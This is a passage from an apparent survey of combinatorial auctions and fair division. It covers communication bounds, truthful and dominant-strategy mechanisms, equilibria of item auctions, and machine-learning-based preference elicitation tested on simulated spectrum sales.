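A simple protocol achieves the fraction of 1/3. It finds one allocation for the subadditive agents alone, at 1/2 of their best welfare, and an optimal one for the single-minded agents alone, then picks the better of the two. For XOS agents this would give only about 0.39, and Qiu and colleagues reach 1/2 by changing Feige's lotteries so that the single-minded agents' goods are decided together.

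The lower fractions apply only when there are many single-minded agents and more than two subadditive agents. With six single-minded agents, a protocol can try all 64 combinations of winners. With only two subadditive agents, 1/2 is still achievable. Single-minded valuations are also extreme complements, outside the subadditive class, so the lower fractions reflect a wider range of valuations as well as a harder search. They are still far better than the 1/√m for general valuations.

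### Payments that reward honesty

The protocols so far rely on honest answers. In the auction with rising prices, the heir's brother pays about 250 for a refrigerator that is worth 250 to him. If he had pretended to want only one refrigerator, the price of both would have stayed at 0, and he would have got his for free.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment rule removes this temptation by charging each agent for the welfare the others lose because she takes part. The brother pays nothing, because his sister gets the same 1,050 with or without him. She pays 500, because he would have had goods worth 750 without her and has 250 with her. An agent's surplus is then the total welfare minus an amount she can't influence, so she does best when the protocol finds the best allocation. For gross substitutes, Nisan and Segal (2002) note in *The Communication Complexity of Efficient Allocation Problems*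 that this adds little communication, since the protocol mainly has to run again with each agent left out.

VCG payments can reward lying when the protocol only approximates the best welfare. If the heir reports honestly in the greedy protocol, she gets the smaller refrigerator and a surplus of 301 − 300 = 1. If she denies wanting the smaller one, her brother gets it, she gets the larger one, and her surplus is 601 − 300 = 301. Her lie happens to raise welfare, but when agents misreport, the protocol's welfare guarantee no longer applies to their true valuations.

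Qiu and Weinberg study a way around this. The designer fixes a restricted set of allocations in advance and finds the exact best one within it, so VCG payments still make honest reporting optimal. A simple version, which goes back to Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira, allows only allocations that give all the goods to one agent or at most one good to each agent. With 100 goods, each agent reports 101 numbers, one for each good and one for the whole set.

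With 100 goods, choosing the better of giving everything to one agent and giving each agent at most one good guarantees subadditive agents at least 1/20 of the best welfare. At most ten agents can hold ten or more goods in the best allocation. If these agents have at least half the welfare, one of them has at least 1/20 of it, and giving her everything preserves that. Otherwise, the agents with fewer than ten goods have more than half. By subadditivity, each one's best single good is worth at least a ninth of her bundle, so giving each of them that good keeps more than 1/20 of the welfare. With m goods, the guarantee is 1/(2√m).

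More elaborate sets of allocations do slightly better. Protocols with such payments are called truthful mechanisms, and the best known deterministic ones reach about √(log m / m) of the optimal welfare for submodular, XOS and subadditive agents, and about (log m)/m for general ones. These fractions are much lower than the constants for honest agents. Qiu and Weinberg prove that no fixed set of allocations can do much better with polynomial communication.

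It is not known whether other truthful mechanisms can. The lower bounds for all truthful mechanisms are only constants, and they apply to special cases. For two XOS agents, 3/4 of the optimal welfare is achievable if the agents are honest, but truthful mechanisms can't get above 3/4 − 1/240. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) proves the first such gap for more than two agents, using a mix of single-minded and subadditive agents. A designer can also give up truthfulness and sell each good separately, but then has to consider how strategic agents would bid.

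### Honesty against any opponent

In these results, "truthful" means that an agent does best by being honest as long as each of the others acts consistently with some valuation. Dominant-strategy mechanisms meet a stronger condition, in which honesty is best whatever the others do, even if no valuation could explain their behaviour.

In *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*, Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak (2022) illustrate the difference between truthfulness and dominant strategies with a single-good auction. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, and the agents bid aloud in turn. An agent who values the good at 10 bids first. Her rival has decided to bid 9 if she bids 10, and 0 otherwise. If she bids honestly, she pays 9 and gains 1. If she bids 11, she pays nothing and gains 10. Honesty is therefore not a dominant strategy. The auction is still truthful, because no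 honest rival would bid this way and honesty is her best response to an honest rival. With sealed bids, honesty is a dominant strategy.

The rival here uses a contingent strategy, which depends on what he has heard. Such strategies greatly increase the communication needed. Suppose Alice and Bob divide four identical goods and pay VCG prices. The table gives the value each extra good adds.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
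|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, valuation 1 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Alice, valuation 2 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Bob, valuation 1 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob, valuation 2 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

In all four combinations, the best allocation gives Alice and Bob two goods each. Bob pays what Alice would gain from also getting his two goods, which is 4 under her first valuation and 9 under her second.

Suppose Bob sends different messages for his two valuations in the opening round, while Alice sends the same message for both of hers. She can then wait for Bob's message before deciding which valuation to act out. If Bob has valuation 1 and sends the honest message, she acts out her second valuation and he pays 9. If he instead sends the message for valuation 2, she acts out her first and he pays 4, so he does better by lying. Alice loses nothing by choosing this way, because she gets two goods and pays 3 in every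 case.

To rule this out, Alice's opening message has to specify her value for the other two goods. Dobzinski and colleagues build large families of valuations in which the same threat arises for almost every division, so her first message must reveal her whole valuation. For identical goods with diminishing returns, a truthful mechanism can find the best division by binary search, with communication polynomial in log m, while a dominant-strategy mechanism needs on the order of m log m bits. For two agents with gross substitutes valuations over non-identical goods, a truthful mechanism needs polynomial communication and a dominant-strategy mechanism needs exponential communication.

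*Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues, 2020) had earlier shown exponential gaps of this kind in specially constructed settings. One gap is between finding an outcome and finding it truthfully, and the other is between truthful and dominant-strategy mechanisms. The result for gross substitutes showed that the problem also arises in a class that auction theorists had regarded as easy.

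For identical goods, approximation solves the problem, because a dominant-strategy mechanism can get as close to the best welfare as the designer likes with few queries. *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, October 2026) proves that approximation does not solve the problem for gross substitutes. Its limits apply to deterministic mechanisms with polynomial communication that never pay agents and never leave an honest agent worse off. The table lists these limits with the other guarantees and omits constant factors in the entries that depend on m.

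| Class | Honest agents | Best known truthful mechanism | Limit for dominant-strategy mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1/√m | (log m)/m | (log m)/m |
| XOS | 0.632 | √(log m / m) | ((log m)/m)^(1/5) |
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 | ((log m)/m)^(1/7) |

The limit for general valuations is tight because Qiu and Weinberg's dominant-strategy mechanism reaches it. For the other two classes, the best known dominant-strategy mechanisms guarantee only about √(log m / m), so there is still a gap.

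Qiu's proof extends the argument about Alice and Bob to many agents. He adds one very valuable good and shows that nearly every agent's first message must signal how much she wants it. He then uses those first messages to build a protocol in which everyone speaks only once, and proves that no such protocol can find the few agents who account for most of the welfare. The argument loses a factor of 800, so for gross substitutes the limit falls below 1 only when m/log m exceeds 800⁷, which requires more than 10²⁰ goods. The proof establishes how the guarantee behaves as m grows, but leaves open what a dominant-strategy mechanism could achieve with 100 goods.

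Qiu's limit is much weaker but holds with only two agents. In that case, guaranteeing 99.99% of the best welfare takes exponential communication, even for a subclass of gross substitutes and even if the mechanism is randomized.

Randomization helps a great deal with rougher approximation guarantees. For general valuations, a random choice among dominant-strategy mechanisms guarantees about 1/√m of the optimal welfare, which matches what is achievable when agents are honest. For XOS valuations, the best known randomized mechanism guarantees about 1/(log log m)².

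Qiu also gives a randomized mechanism for two submodular agents that guarantees 0.618 of the best welfare. It hands out some of the goods at random. For each of the others, both agents state a value, and the one who states the higher value gets the right to buy the good at the other's stated value. Each agent then buys whichever of the goods available to her she wants. An agent who states a high value for each of two refrigerators can therefore buy only one.

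## Equilibrium theorems: simple reports from agents with richer valuations

Designers often ask for one number per good even when they suspect that agents' valuations are not additive. The survey *Fair Allocation of goods and chores* (2023) notes that most papers assume additive valuations, which it describes as "simple yet accurate". How much is lost by this simplification depends on whether agents answer honestly or adapt their answers to the format.

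### Fair on paper

As with the heir's refrigerators, additive reports can fail to reveal envy when goods are substitutes, and taking turns can then violate EF1 by an arbitrarily large amount. Suppose agent 1 needs only one of a, b and f, worth 10 each to her, and also values c, d and e at 9 each, whatever else she has. Agent 2 likes c, d and e best. A website that takes turns using their additive reports gives a, b and f to agent 1 and the rest to agent 2. According to her report, her bundle is worth 30 and his is worth 27. Her bundle is actually worth only 10 to her, and his is worth 18 to her even without one good, so EF1 fails.

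With k goods of each kind, her bundle has a true value of 10 to her, and his is worth 9(k − 1) to her after one good is removed. For k = 10, these values are 10 and 81. The fraction of EF1 that she gets shrinks towards 0 as k grows, although her valuation satisfies gross substitutes and she reported every number correctly.

No deterministic rule that uses only single-good values can guarantee two agents more than 1/(m/2 − 1) of EF1 with m goods. Suppose both agents report 1 for each of 20 goods. Any allocation gives one agent at most ten goods. Her reports are consistent with the goods she received being perfect substitutes for her while her values for the others add up. Her bundle is then worth at most 1 to her, and the other bundle is worth at least 9 after losing a good, so she gets at most 1/9 of EF1. Letting the agents take turns picking goods achieves the general bound if their valuations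 are subadditive. Apart from the other agent's first pick, the other bundle has at most m/2 − 1 goods, and each is worth no more to an agent than her own first pick.

Few published theorems address this loss directly. *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences* (2026) covers a different error, in which valuations are additive but the numbers are slightly off. If the goods' values come from a distribution in which no two agents are identical up to scale, and there are enough goods, an algorithm can find an envy-free allocation from the noisy numbers with high probability. That result doesn't help agent 1, whose numbers are exact.

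*Fair and Almost Truthful Mechanisms for Additive Valuations and Beyond* (2023) observes that ordinary turn-taking has no known fairness guarantee for submodular agents, and studies a version in which each agent picks the good that adds most to what she already holds. In the example, agent 1 would take a, then d, then a leftover refrigerator-like good such as b, for a total of 19. This version always gives submodular agents at least 1/2-EF1, but it needs to know what each good adds at each turn, so the additive form no longer suffices. It also rewards lying, since one of n agents may be able to multiply her value by as much as n by misreporting.

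Simple reports can also work better when agents are strategic. *Round-Robin Beyond Additive Agents* (2023) studies ordinary turn-taking among agents who submit rankings and know what the others want. In the paper's "bluff profile", everyone submits the same ranking, which is the order in which the goods would be taken if each agent always picked the good that added most to her value. Here that order is a, c, d, e, b, f, and agent 1 again gets a, d and b, worth 19. She could get c, d and b, worth 28, by ranking c first. But no submodular agent can more than double her value by deviating from the bluff profile, and the bluff profile's allocation is 1/2-EF1 by the true valuations. The paper also proves that every approximate equilibrium of this procedure is approximately EF1. The guarantee depends on agents knowing one another's tastes well enough to bluff, which is plausible for siblings but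 not for strangers on a website.

### One auction per good

Auction theorists have studied this kind of adaptation in more depth. Their counterpart of the additive report is the simultaneous item auction, in which each agent submits one sealed bid per good and the seller auctions each good separately, all at the same time.

The heir who needs one refrigerator cannot fill in this form truthfully. If she bids close to 300 on both, she may have to pay for both. If she bids on only one, she may lose it while the other sells for almost nothing. Theorists therefore study equilibria, where no agent expects to gain by bidding differently, given how the others bid. The price of anarchy is the welfare at the worst equilibrium as a fraction of the best possible welfare.

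Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, give an example that fits the heir and her brother. Suppose each needs one refrigerator, values either of the two at 300, and may bid on only one. Winners pay their own bids. In one equilibrium, each chooses a refrigerator at random and bids a random amount between 0 and 150, where the chance of bidding at most b is b/(300 − b). If the heir bids b, she wins with probability

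1/2 + 1/2 · b/(300 − b) = 150/(300 − b).

She gains 300 − b when she wins, so every bid in the range gives her an expected surplus of 150, and bids above the range give less. Half the time both agents choose the same refrigerator and the other goes unsold, so expected welfare is 450 out of a possible 600. With n agents and n refrigerators, the chance that nobody chooses a given refrigerator is the same as in Feige's lotteries, so welfare falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible.

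The loss comes from the randomness. If each sibling had settled on a different refrigerator, both would have got one almost free. Bikhchandani proved in 1999 that equilibria without randomness are fully efficient in first-price item auctions when agents know each other's valuations. Because prices are then predictable, an agent who lacks a good that the best allocation would give her can bid just above its price. But such equilibria exist only when one price per good can support the best allocation. Gross substitutes valuations guarantee that such prices exist, but wider classes don't.

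Uncertainty about others' values can cause losses even with a single good. Suppose a sister's value for the piano is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and her brother's anything from 0 to 200. At equilibrium she bids more than he would for the same value, because she expects stiffer competition. If the piano is worth 80 to her and 90 to him, she bids about 46, he bids about 40, and she gets it.

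### Bidding half

Working out the equilibria of a large item auction is usually infeasible, but we can bound welfare from below without doing so. At an equilibrium, each agent does at least as well as she would with any other bid, so it is enough to find one alternative bid for each agent that never does too badly.

Suppose a single good is worth v to her and sells at equilibrium for a price p. She could bid v/2. If that beats the other bids, she gains v/2. If it doesn't, p is at least v/2, so her gain of 0 is at least v/2 − p. Either way she gains at least v/2 − p, and she can make this bid without knowing p.

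An XOS agent can do the same with a whole bundle. She takes the bundle that she would receive in the best allocation, finds the additive list that gives its value, and bids half of each entry. For the sister who wants furniture in one wood, that means bidding 1 on each oak good. If the rival bids are 0.5 on the chair and 1.5 on the desk, she wins only the chair and gains 2 − 1 = 1, which is more than half the pair's value minus both prices. The calculation for all agents together then runs as follows:

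1. Each agent's surplus at equilibrium is at least half the value of her bundle in the best allocation, minus the prices of the goods in it.
2. Adding this up over the agents, total surplus is at least half the best welfare minus the seller's revenue.
3. Welfare is total surplus plus revenue, so it is at least half the best welfare.

A random bid improves the factor from 1/2 to 1 − 1/e. The agent draws her bid b from [0, (1 − 1/e)v] with density 1/(v − b). If she wins, she gains v − b, which cancels the density, so her expected gain is at least (1 − 1/e)v − p for every price p. Submodular valuations are XOS, so the same guarantee covers them.

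An agent who doesn't know the others' valuations doesn't know which bundle the best allocation would give her. She can draw imaginary valuations for the others from the distribution everyone expects, and bid for the bundle she would get if those were real. The proof still works if the agents' valuations are independent. The guarantee also covers agents who bid in the same auction many times and, on average, do as well as they would have done with any fixed set of bids.

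Subadditive agents are harder to handle because they have no list showing how to spread their bids over a bundle. In *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient*, Feldman, Fu and colleagues (2012) have the agent draw a set of imaginary rival bids from the same distribution as the real ones and submit it as her own. The imaginary and real bids are equally likely to be swapped, so she is as likely to win some part of the bundle as to win exactly the remainder. If three goods are worth 5 together, for example, she might win one good worth 2 in one case and the other two, worth 3, in the swapped case. By subadditivity, her values in the two cases always add up to at least the value of the bundle, so on average she wins at least half that value. She pays on average no more than the rival bids. This guarantees 1/2 of the best welfare, whereas earlier guarantees shrank as the number of agents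 grew.

Neither fraction can be improved for this auction. *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* (2013) constructs equilibria that achieve only 1 − 1/e of the optimal welfare for submodular agents, and others that achieve only 1/2 for subadditive agents, even with two agents and identical goods. The submodular examples need only OXS valuations, a small subclass of gross substitutes. Prices that support the best allocation exist for such agents, but agents who randomise their bids can miss it.

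### Paying the second-highest bid

Many sellers charge the winner the second-highest bid. With one good, this makes honest bidding optimal, but it also allows inefficient equilibria. Suppose an heir values a piano at 500 and bids 0, while a neighbour values it at 1 and bids 1,000. The neighbour wins and pays nothing. The heir could win only by paying 1,000, so neither gains by changing their bid. This is an equilibrium, even though the piano goes to the person who values it less.

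Theorems about second-price item auctions therefore assume that agents don't overbid. The strong version requires that an agent's bids on the goods in any bundle add up to no more than the bundle's value to her. The heir who needs one refrigerator could not bid 300 on each of the two, since the pair is worth only 300 to her. The weak version requires only that, on average, the goods she wins are worth at least her bids on them, so she can bid 300 on each as long as she never wins both. Feldman and colleagues prove that, under either version, subadditive agents get at least 1/4 of the best possible welfare in equilibrium. For XOS agents, Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira proved in 2008 that the share is at least 1/2 under the strong version.

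The true guarantee may be higher than 1/4, since the worst equilibria known for subadditive agents with independent valuations lose only slightly more than half the welfare. But Bhawalkar and Roughgarden showed that when the valuations of n agents are correlated, the fraction of the optimal welfare kept in equilibrium can fall at least as fast as 1/n^(1/4), which is about a third for 100 agents, ignoring constants.

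### Equilibria as certificates

A cleverer auction might do better with equally short bids. In *Barriers to Near-Optimal Equilibria*, Roughgarden rules out most of the improvement for subadditive agents, whatever the rules for allocation and payment. His proof uses an equilibrium as a certificate, something that is hard to find but easy to check:

1. Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira had studied n subadditive agents who value every non-empty bundle at 1 or 2. In some of their instances the best welfare is 2n, and in others it is at most n + 1. They proved that agents need exponential communication to confirm that they are in the first case, even if someone who knows all the valuations offers them a hint.
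2. Suppose an auction with short bids guaranteed 51% of the best welfare at every equilibrium. The hint could then be an equilibrium. Each agent would check privately that she couldn't gain by bidding differently, and announce her expected value.
3. If the best welfare is n + 1, these values add up to at most n + 1. If it is 2n, they add up to at least 1.02n, which is larger once n exceeds 50. The agents could therefore tell the cases apart with little communication, which contradicts step 1.

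Writing down an equilibrium can take exponentially many bits, because agents may randomize over a very large number of bids. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that some near-equilibrium always has a short description, in which each agent chooses at random from a limited list of bids. The list's length grows with the logarithm of the number of possible bids, so the proof covers any auction whose bids contain far fewer than exponentially many numbers.

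The list is shorter than a full report only when there are many goods. With two agents, 20 goods, whole-number bids from 0 to 100 and a tolerance of 10% of the highest possible value, the formula allows about 450,000 sets of bids per agent, or nine million numbers, which is more than a full report contains. With 40 goods, the list takes about 36 million numbers, while a full report takes more than a trillion. The barrier therefore applies to large auctions but doesn't constrain one with 20 goods.

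The table shows what is known for each class, as fractions of the best welfare.

| Class | Guarantee of first-price item auctions | Limit for any auction with short bids |
|---|---|---|
| General | between about 1/m and 1/√m | about 1/√m |
| Subadditive | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| XOS | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| Submodular | 0.632 | 0.816 |
| Gross substitutes | 0.632 | none from this argument |

For subadditive and XOS agents, then, no auction with short bids has a better worst-case guarantee than selling the goods separately. The limits on these auctions match the communication bounds for honest agents because Roughgarden derives them from those bounds. His method can't lower the submodular limit to 0.632, because a protocol with honest agents does slightly better than that. He left open whether some simple auction also beats 0.632.

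The barrier applies to approximate equilibria, so exact ones could in principle be better. Roughgarden thinks this makes little practical difference, partly because every known method of proving a guarantee for exact equilibria gives nearly the same guarantee for approximate ones. The barrier does not apply to equilibria without randomness, because they may exist only when the allocation problem is easy.

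In *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* (2014), Roughgarden also argues that the fractions are meant to separate tolerable restrictions from intolerable ones, not to forecast performance, and that the 100% benchmark is usually unattainable. A designer choosing between item bids and bundle bids would be comparing 63% of an ideal with whatever a more complicated auction achieves in practice, which could be less.

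### Equilibria that agents may not reach

The guarantees apply only if agents reach an equilibrium. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2016), in *Simple Mechanisms for Agents with Complements*, cite several results suggesting that finding one is computationally intractable in item auctions. Even checking whether one's own bids are a best response to the others' may be intractable.

They respond with an auction that uses an even shorter form, introduced earlier by Devanur and colleagues. Each agent submits a single number. The agents then choose in descending order of their numbers, and each may buy any of the remaining goods, paying her number for each one. Agents have no reason to act strategically in the second stage, so each only has to learn which number works well, and simple trial-and-error methods can do that quickly. The guarantee is weaker, on the order of 1/log m of the optimal welfare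 for subadditive agents and m goods. For XOS agents and 100 goods, the paper's formula gives about 6%, compared with 63% for item auctions at equilibria that agents may never find.

For sellers who care more about revenue than welfare, Cai, Chen and Wu (2023) prove in *Simultaneous Auctions are Approximately Revenue-Optimal for Subadditive Bidders* that first-price item auctions can secure a constant fraction of the highest possible revenue. The seller must either charge each agent a personal entry fee or give each agent a personal minimum price for each good. To set these, the seller needs to know the distribution of each agent's valuation, and the proof assumes that what agents know about one good is independent of what they know about the others.

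### Complements

Item auctions can fail badly when goods are worth more together. Suppose a company values a set of 100 radio licences at 10 and any smaller set at nothing, while a rival needs any one licence and values it at 1. The best allocation gives the company all 100. But whenever the company bids, it risks paying for 99 licences that are useless without the last one, which auction theorists call the exposure problem.

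In one equilibrium, the rival picks a licence at random and bids at most 0.1 on it. The company stays out nine times in ten, and otherwise places the same small bid on every licence. It gets the full set only about 5% of the time, and expected welfare is about 1.5 out of 10. Hassidim, Kaplan, Mansour and Nisan proved in 2011 that the loss can grow with the number of goods m, leaving roughly 1/√m of the best welfare. Roughgarden's barrier implies that no other auction with short bids can guarantee a constant fraction.

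The loss is smaller when complements come in small groups. Suppose an agent values a bundle at the highest total that any of several lists gives it, where each list puts non-negative amounts on single goods and on groups of at most k goods. Feige and colleagues proved that first-price item auctions then keep at least 1/(2k) of the best welfare, which is 1/4 for pairs such as shoes. With no limit on complements, the paper on agents with complements proposes tossing a coin to choose between the one-number auction and a first-price auction for all the goods as a single lot. For m goods, this guarantees (1 − 1/e)/(4√m) of the best welfare, or about 1.6% when m is 100. Running both auctions and keeping the better outcome can leave only about 1/m of the best welfare, because agents change their bids when they know the seller will choose.

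### A measure of expressiveness

These theorems compare particular reporting forms. *A Theory of Expressiveness in Mechanisms* (Benisch, Sadeh and Sandholm, 2008) introduces measures of expressiveness that apply to any form. One of them, the impact dimension, counts the different ways an agent can make the outcome depend on what the others report.

A woman values a pair of shoes at 10.5 and a single shoe at nothing. She doesn't know whether her rivals will bid 4 on the left shoe and 6 on the right, or 7 on the left and 4 on the right. In each case she could end up with neither shoe, the left, the right or both, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of outcomes. Bidding separately on each shoe allows nine of these, because her bid on the left shoe can lose in both cases, win only in the first, or win in both, and her bid on the right shoe can lose in both, win only in the second, or win in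 both. She wants to buy the pair when it costs 10 and nothing when it costs 11, but none of the nine combinations does this. She could do so if the form also accepted a bid on the pair.

Benisch and colleagues prove an upper bound on expected welfare at a mechanism's best equilibrium. The bound depends only on how expressive the mechanism is. It rises strictly as agents gain more ways to affect the outcome, and a small increase in expressiveness can raise it by an arbitrarily large factor. Benisch, Sadeh and Sandholm simulated search advertising auctions in which each advertiser names a single price for all positions on the page. They found large welfare losses when some advertisers wanted the top positions and others preferred the middle. A slightly more expressive variant removed almost all of the loss in every setting they tried.

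More expressiveness can also reduce welfare. Dütting, Henzinger and Starnberger (2013), in *Valuation Compressions in VCG-Based Combinatorial Auctions*, study agents who must report within a narrow class, such as additive bids, and pay VCG prices based on those reports. They bound the welfare lost at equilibrium and find that the loss grows as the permitted class gets wider. This is compatible with the result of Benisch and colleagues because they bound welfare at the best equilibrium, while Dütting and colleagues bound it at the worst. A wider class lets agents express more of what they want, but it also gives them more ways to settle on bids that block each other.

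## Simulations of elicitation by machine learning and language models

Asking for one bid per good restricts in advance what agents can express. Other auction designs leave the valuation class open and limit the number of questions instead. The auctioneer asks each agent perhaps 100 questions, using the answers so far to choose the next one. No such auction can guarantee high welfare for every possible valuation, so researchers test their designs on simulated agents. They report efficiency, which is welfare as a fraction of the best possible.

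In an early test, Hudson and Sandholm's *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions* (2002) found that the share of the full reports collected by selective questions shrinks toward zero as the number of goods grows. But 1% of a full report on 30 goods is still more than ten million numbers, so later designs fix the number of questions and measure how much welfare can be reached with them.

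### One round with a learned model

Brero, Lubin and Seuken (2019), in *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, use value queries in a loop:

1. Each agent states her values for a few random bundles.
2. The auctioneer fits a statistical model to each agent's answers. The model predicts her value for every bundle.
3. The auctioneer computes the allocation with the highest total predicted value.
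4. She asks each agent for the value of her bundle in that allocation. If an agent has already valued it, the auctioneer uses the best allocation that gives this agent a new bundle.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the questions run out. The auctioneer then chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, using only bundles that agents have actually valued.

The bundles in step 3 don't overlap, so agents' answers usually fit together in a possible final allocation.

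In a small instance adapted from theirs, the heir has room for only one more piece of furniture. Her brother has room for both. The auctioneer first asks her about the desk and him about the pair, then fits an additive model to each answer:

| | Piano | Desk | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heir's true values | 200 | 110 | 200 |
| Her model after one answer | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| Brother's true values | 100 | 100 | 200 |
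| His model after one answer | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Under these models, the best allocation gives her the desk and him the piano, for a total of 210. She has already valued the desk, so the auctioneer considers the allocations that would give her something new. Giving her both goods has a predicted value of 110, and giving her the piano and him the desk has a predicted value of 100. The auctioneer therefore asks her about both goods and him about the piano. They answer 200 and 100. The best allocation of bundles they have valued is still the desk for her and the piano for him, which achieves 70% of the best possible welfare of 300.

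In the second round her model assigns the piano a value of 90. The only questions left are her value for the piano and his for the desk, and the answers are enough to find the best allocation. By then both have given full reports, so the loop has saved no questions, though with only two goods there was little room to save any.

Brero and colleagues also let agents volunteer a few values at the start. If the heir volunteers that the piano is worth 200 to her, her model predicts that the pair is worth 310 to her, and the best predicted allocation gives her everything. The auctioneer needs a new question for the brother, asks him about the desk, and finds the best allocation in the first round.

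The heir's valuation isn't additive, but the additive model's mistake only delayed the right question, because the final allocation uses reported values rather than predictions. In one simulated sale of 18 radio licences, Brero and colleagues fitted additive models to random bundles and allocated the licences by the models' predictions, which gave an efficiency of at most 78.6%. When the same kind of model chose the questions in a 500-query auction, efficiency was 98.3%. The auction also collected more answers, so the difference isn't entirely due to how the model was used.

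A model that also includes an adjustment for each pair of goods did better in both roles, with 92.6% and 99.6%. More flexible models predicted bundle values even more accurately, but finding the best allocation under them took too long. With a one-minute limit on each search, their predicted allocations reached at most about 88%.

Brero and colleagues bound the welfare lost to prediction error. With ten agents, if each agent's model is off by at most 1% of the optimal welfare, on both the optimal allocation and the allocation with the highest predicted welfare, the auction loses at most 20% of the optimal welfare. The auctioneer can't check this condition during a sale because she doesn't know the true values.

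### Simulated spectrum sales

The usual benchmark is the combinatorial clock auction, which governments use to sell radio spectrum. It first raises the prices of goods with too much demand, much like the auction for gross substitutes. Agents may then state values for bundles of their choice in a supplementary round.

The Spectrum Auction Test Suite, a software package, generates the simulated agents' valuations for licences. In its global-synergy sale, seven agents compete for 18 licences, and each extra licence of interest raises a bundle's value by a percentage. The local-synergy sale has six agents and 18 licences on a grid, where neighbouring licences are worth more together. The multi-region sale has ten agents and 98 licences, and imitates a large Canadian auction. The goods are partly complements, so the subadditive guarantees don't apply. For 98 goods with general valuations, the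 theorems guarantee only about a tenth of the best possible welfare.

Brero and colleagues allowed 100 questions per agent in the global-synergy sale and 500 in the other two. Their results, as percentages of the best welfare, were:

| Simulated sale | Learned auction, additive model | Learned auction, pairwise model | Clock auction, no supplementary round | Clock auction, ideal supplementary round |
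|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global synergy | 99.7 | 100 | 88.8 | 100 |
| Local synergy | 98.3 | 99.6 | 82.4 | 99.9 |
| Multi-region | 93.9 | 96.4 | 93.2 | 94.2 |

A random allocation reached about 20% in the two small sales and 34% in the large one.

The last column assumes that agents find the 100 or 500 bundles that would be most profitable at the final prices and report their true values. In the local-synergy sale, most agents care about few bundles, so 500 reports cover nearly everything they want, and the clock auction does slightly better. In the multi-region sale, agents are interested in very many of the roughly 3 × 10²⁹ bundles, and the learned auction does better by 2.2 percentage points.

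Working out exact values takes a lot of effort. In *iMLCA* (Lubin, Seuken and colleagues, 2020), agents instead give upper and lower bounds, and the auctioneer asks them to narrow the bounds only on relevant bundles. Efficiency matched that of the version with exact values.

### Demand queries first, then value queries

Asking agents to value random bundles is a poor way to start elicitation. *Prices, Bids, Values* (Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues, 2024) compares it to asking a shopper who wants to bake a cake what 30 frying pans and 500 coconuts are worth. The shopper can more easily answer a demand query, which means looking at prices and saying what she would buy. For this reason, the auction in *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (Soumalias, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2023) uses only demand queries. It trains a model of each agent on her answers and searches for prices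 at which the models predict that demand will match supply.

Demand queries alone can miss the best allocation, however many the auctioneer asks. Suppose ten identical goods are for sale. Agent 1 values any number of them at 100. Agent 2 values x of them at 9x + x²/25, so each extra good adds a little more than the one before. The best allocation gives agent 1 one good and agent 2 nine, with welfare of 100 + 84.24 = 184.24. But agent 2 values ten goods at 94, or 9.40 each, and any smaller number at less per good. She therefore buys all ten when the price per good is below 9.40 and none when it is above. The auctioneer never learns her value for nine, and the best allocation based on the answers has welfare of 100, or 54% of the optimum. One value query about nine goods would raise this to 100%.

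A model trained on agent 2's purchases leads to that question. It estimates her value at about 9.40 per good and so predicts about 85 for nine, which makes the split of one and nine look best. Soumalias and colleagues use the same order, with 40 demand queries followed by up to 60 value queries. Their models are monotone-value networks, neural networks that Weissteiner and colleagues designed so that extra goods never lower the predicted value. These networks can represent any general valuation.

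The switch between the two kinds of question needs care, because a purchase reveals only that a bundle is worth at least its price. Suppose agent 1 wants one of two goods and values the first at 400 and the second at 2. Agent 2 values the first at 1.10 and has no use for the second. At prices of 1.20 and 1, only agent 1 buys the first good, and the auctioneer rightly plans to give it to her. The auctioneer then tries prices of 401 and 1, and agent 1 chooses the second good. From an earlier round at a price of 1, the auctioneer also knows that the first good is worth at least 1 to agent 2. Giving the first good to agent 2 and the second to agent 1 now has a guaranteed value of 1 + 1 = 2, against 1.20 for the original plan, so the auctioneer switches and welfare falls from 400 to 3.10.

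The remedy is to begin the value queries by asking each agent about the bundle she would currently receive. Agent 1 would answer 400, and the plan would stay the same. In the multi-region simulations, leaving out this question lowered efficiency by 7.3 percentage points, and recovering that loss took 20 more questions.

After 100 questions per agent, the simulated auctions reached these percentages of the best welfare:

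| Simulated sale | Demand, then value queries | Value queries only | Demand queries only | Clock auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global synergy | 100 | – | 98.2 | 90.4 |
| Local synergy | 99.96 | 99.6 | 91.6 | 82.6 |
| Single region | 100 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Multi-region | 95.2 | 92.2 | 93.1 | 92.5 |

The single-region sale has seven agents and 29 licences of only three kinds. The value-query column shows results for an auction by Weissteiner and colleagues that favours bundles whose value might be high.

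The mixed design does best in every comparison, but the clock auction's figures are close to those Brero and colleagues measured without a supplementary round. An ideal supplementary round raised the local-synergy result from 82.4% to 99.9%, so the mixed design has no real advantage there except that it asks fewer questions. In the multi-region sale, the older learned auction reached 96.4% with 500 questions, so part of the gap in the last row shrinks when agents answer more questions. The two studies used different versions of the test suite, so a one-point difference between them means little.

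Soumalias and colleagues also tested how well models learn from each kind of query. For a national agent in the multi-region sale, they compared 60 value queries on random bundles, 60 demand queries, and a mix of 40 demand and 20 value queries. On the bundles she would buy at some prices, the average errors were 23.6%, 12.8% and 4.4% of a typical bundle's value, respectively. Random value queries rarely cover bundles like the ones she wants, and demand queries show which bundles she prefers but not how much they are worth to her. Accuracy on random bundles, the goal in Balcan and Harvey's learning model, is therefore not enough for an auctioneer. In the two synergy sales, though, one kind of query alone did at least as well as the mix on the bundles agents would buy.

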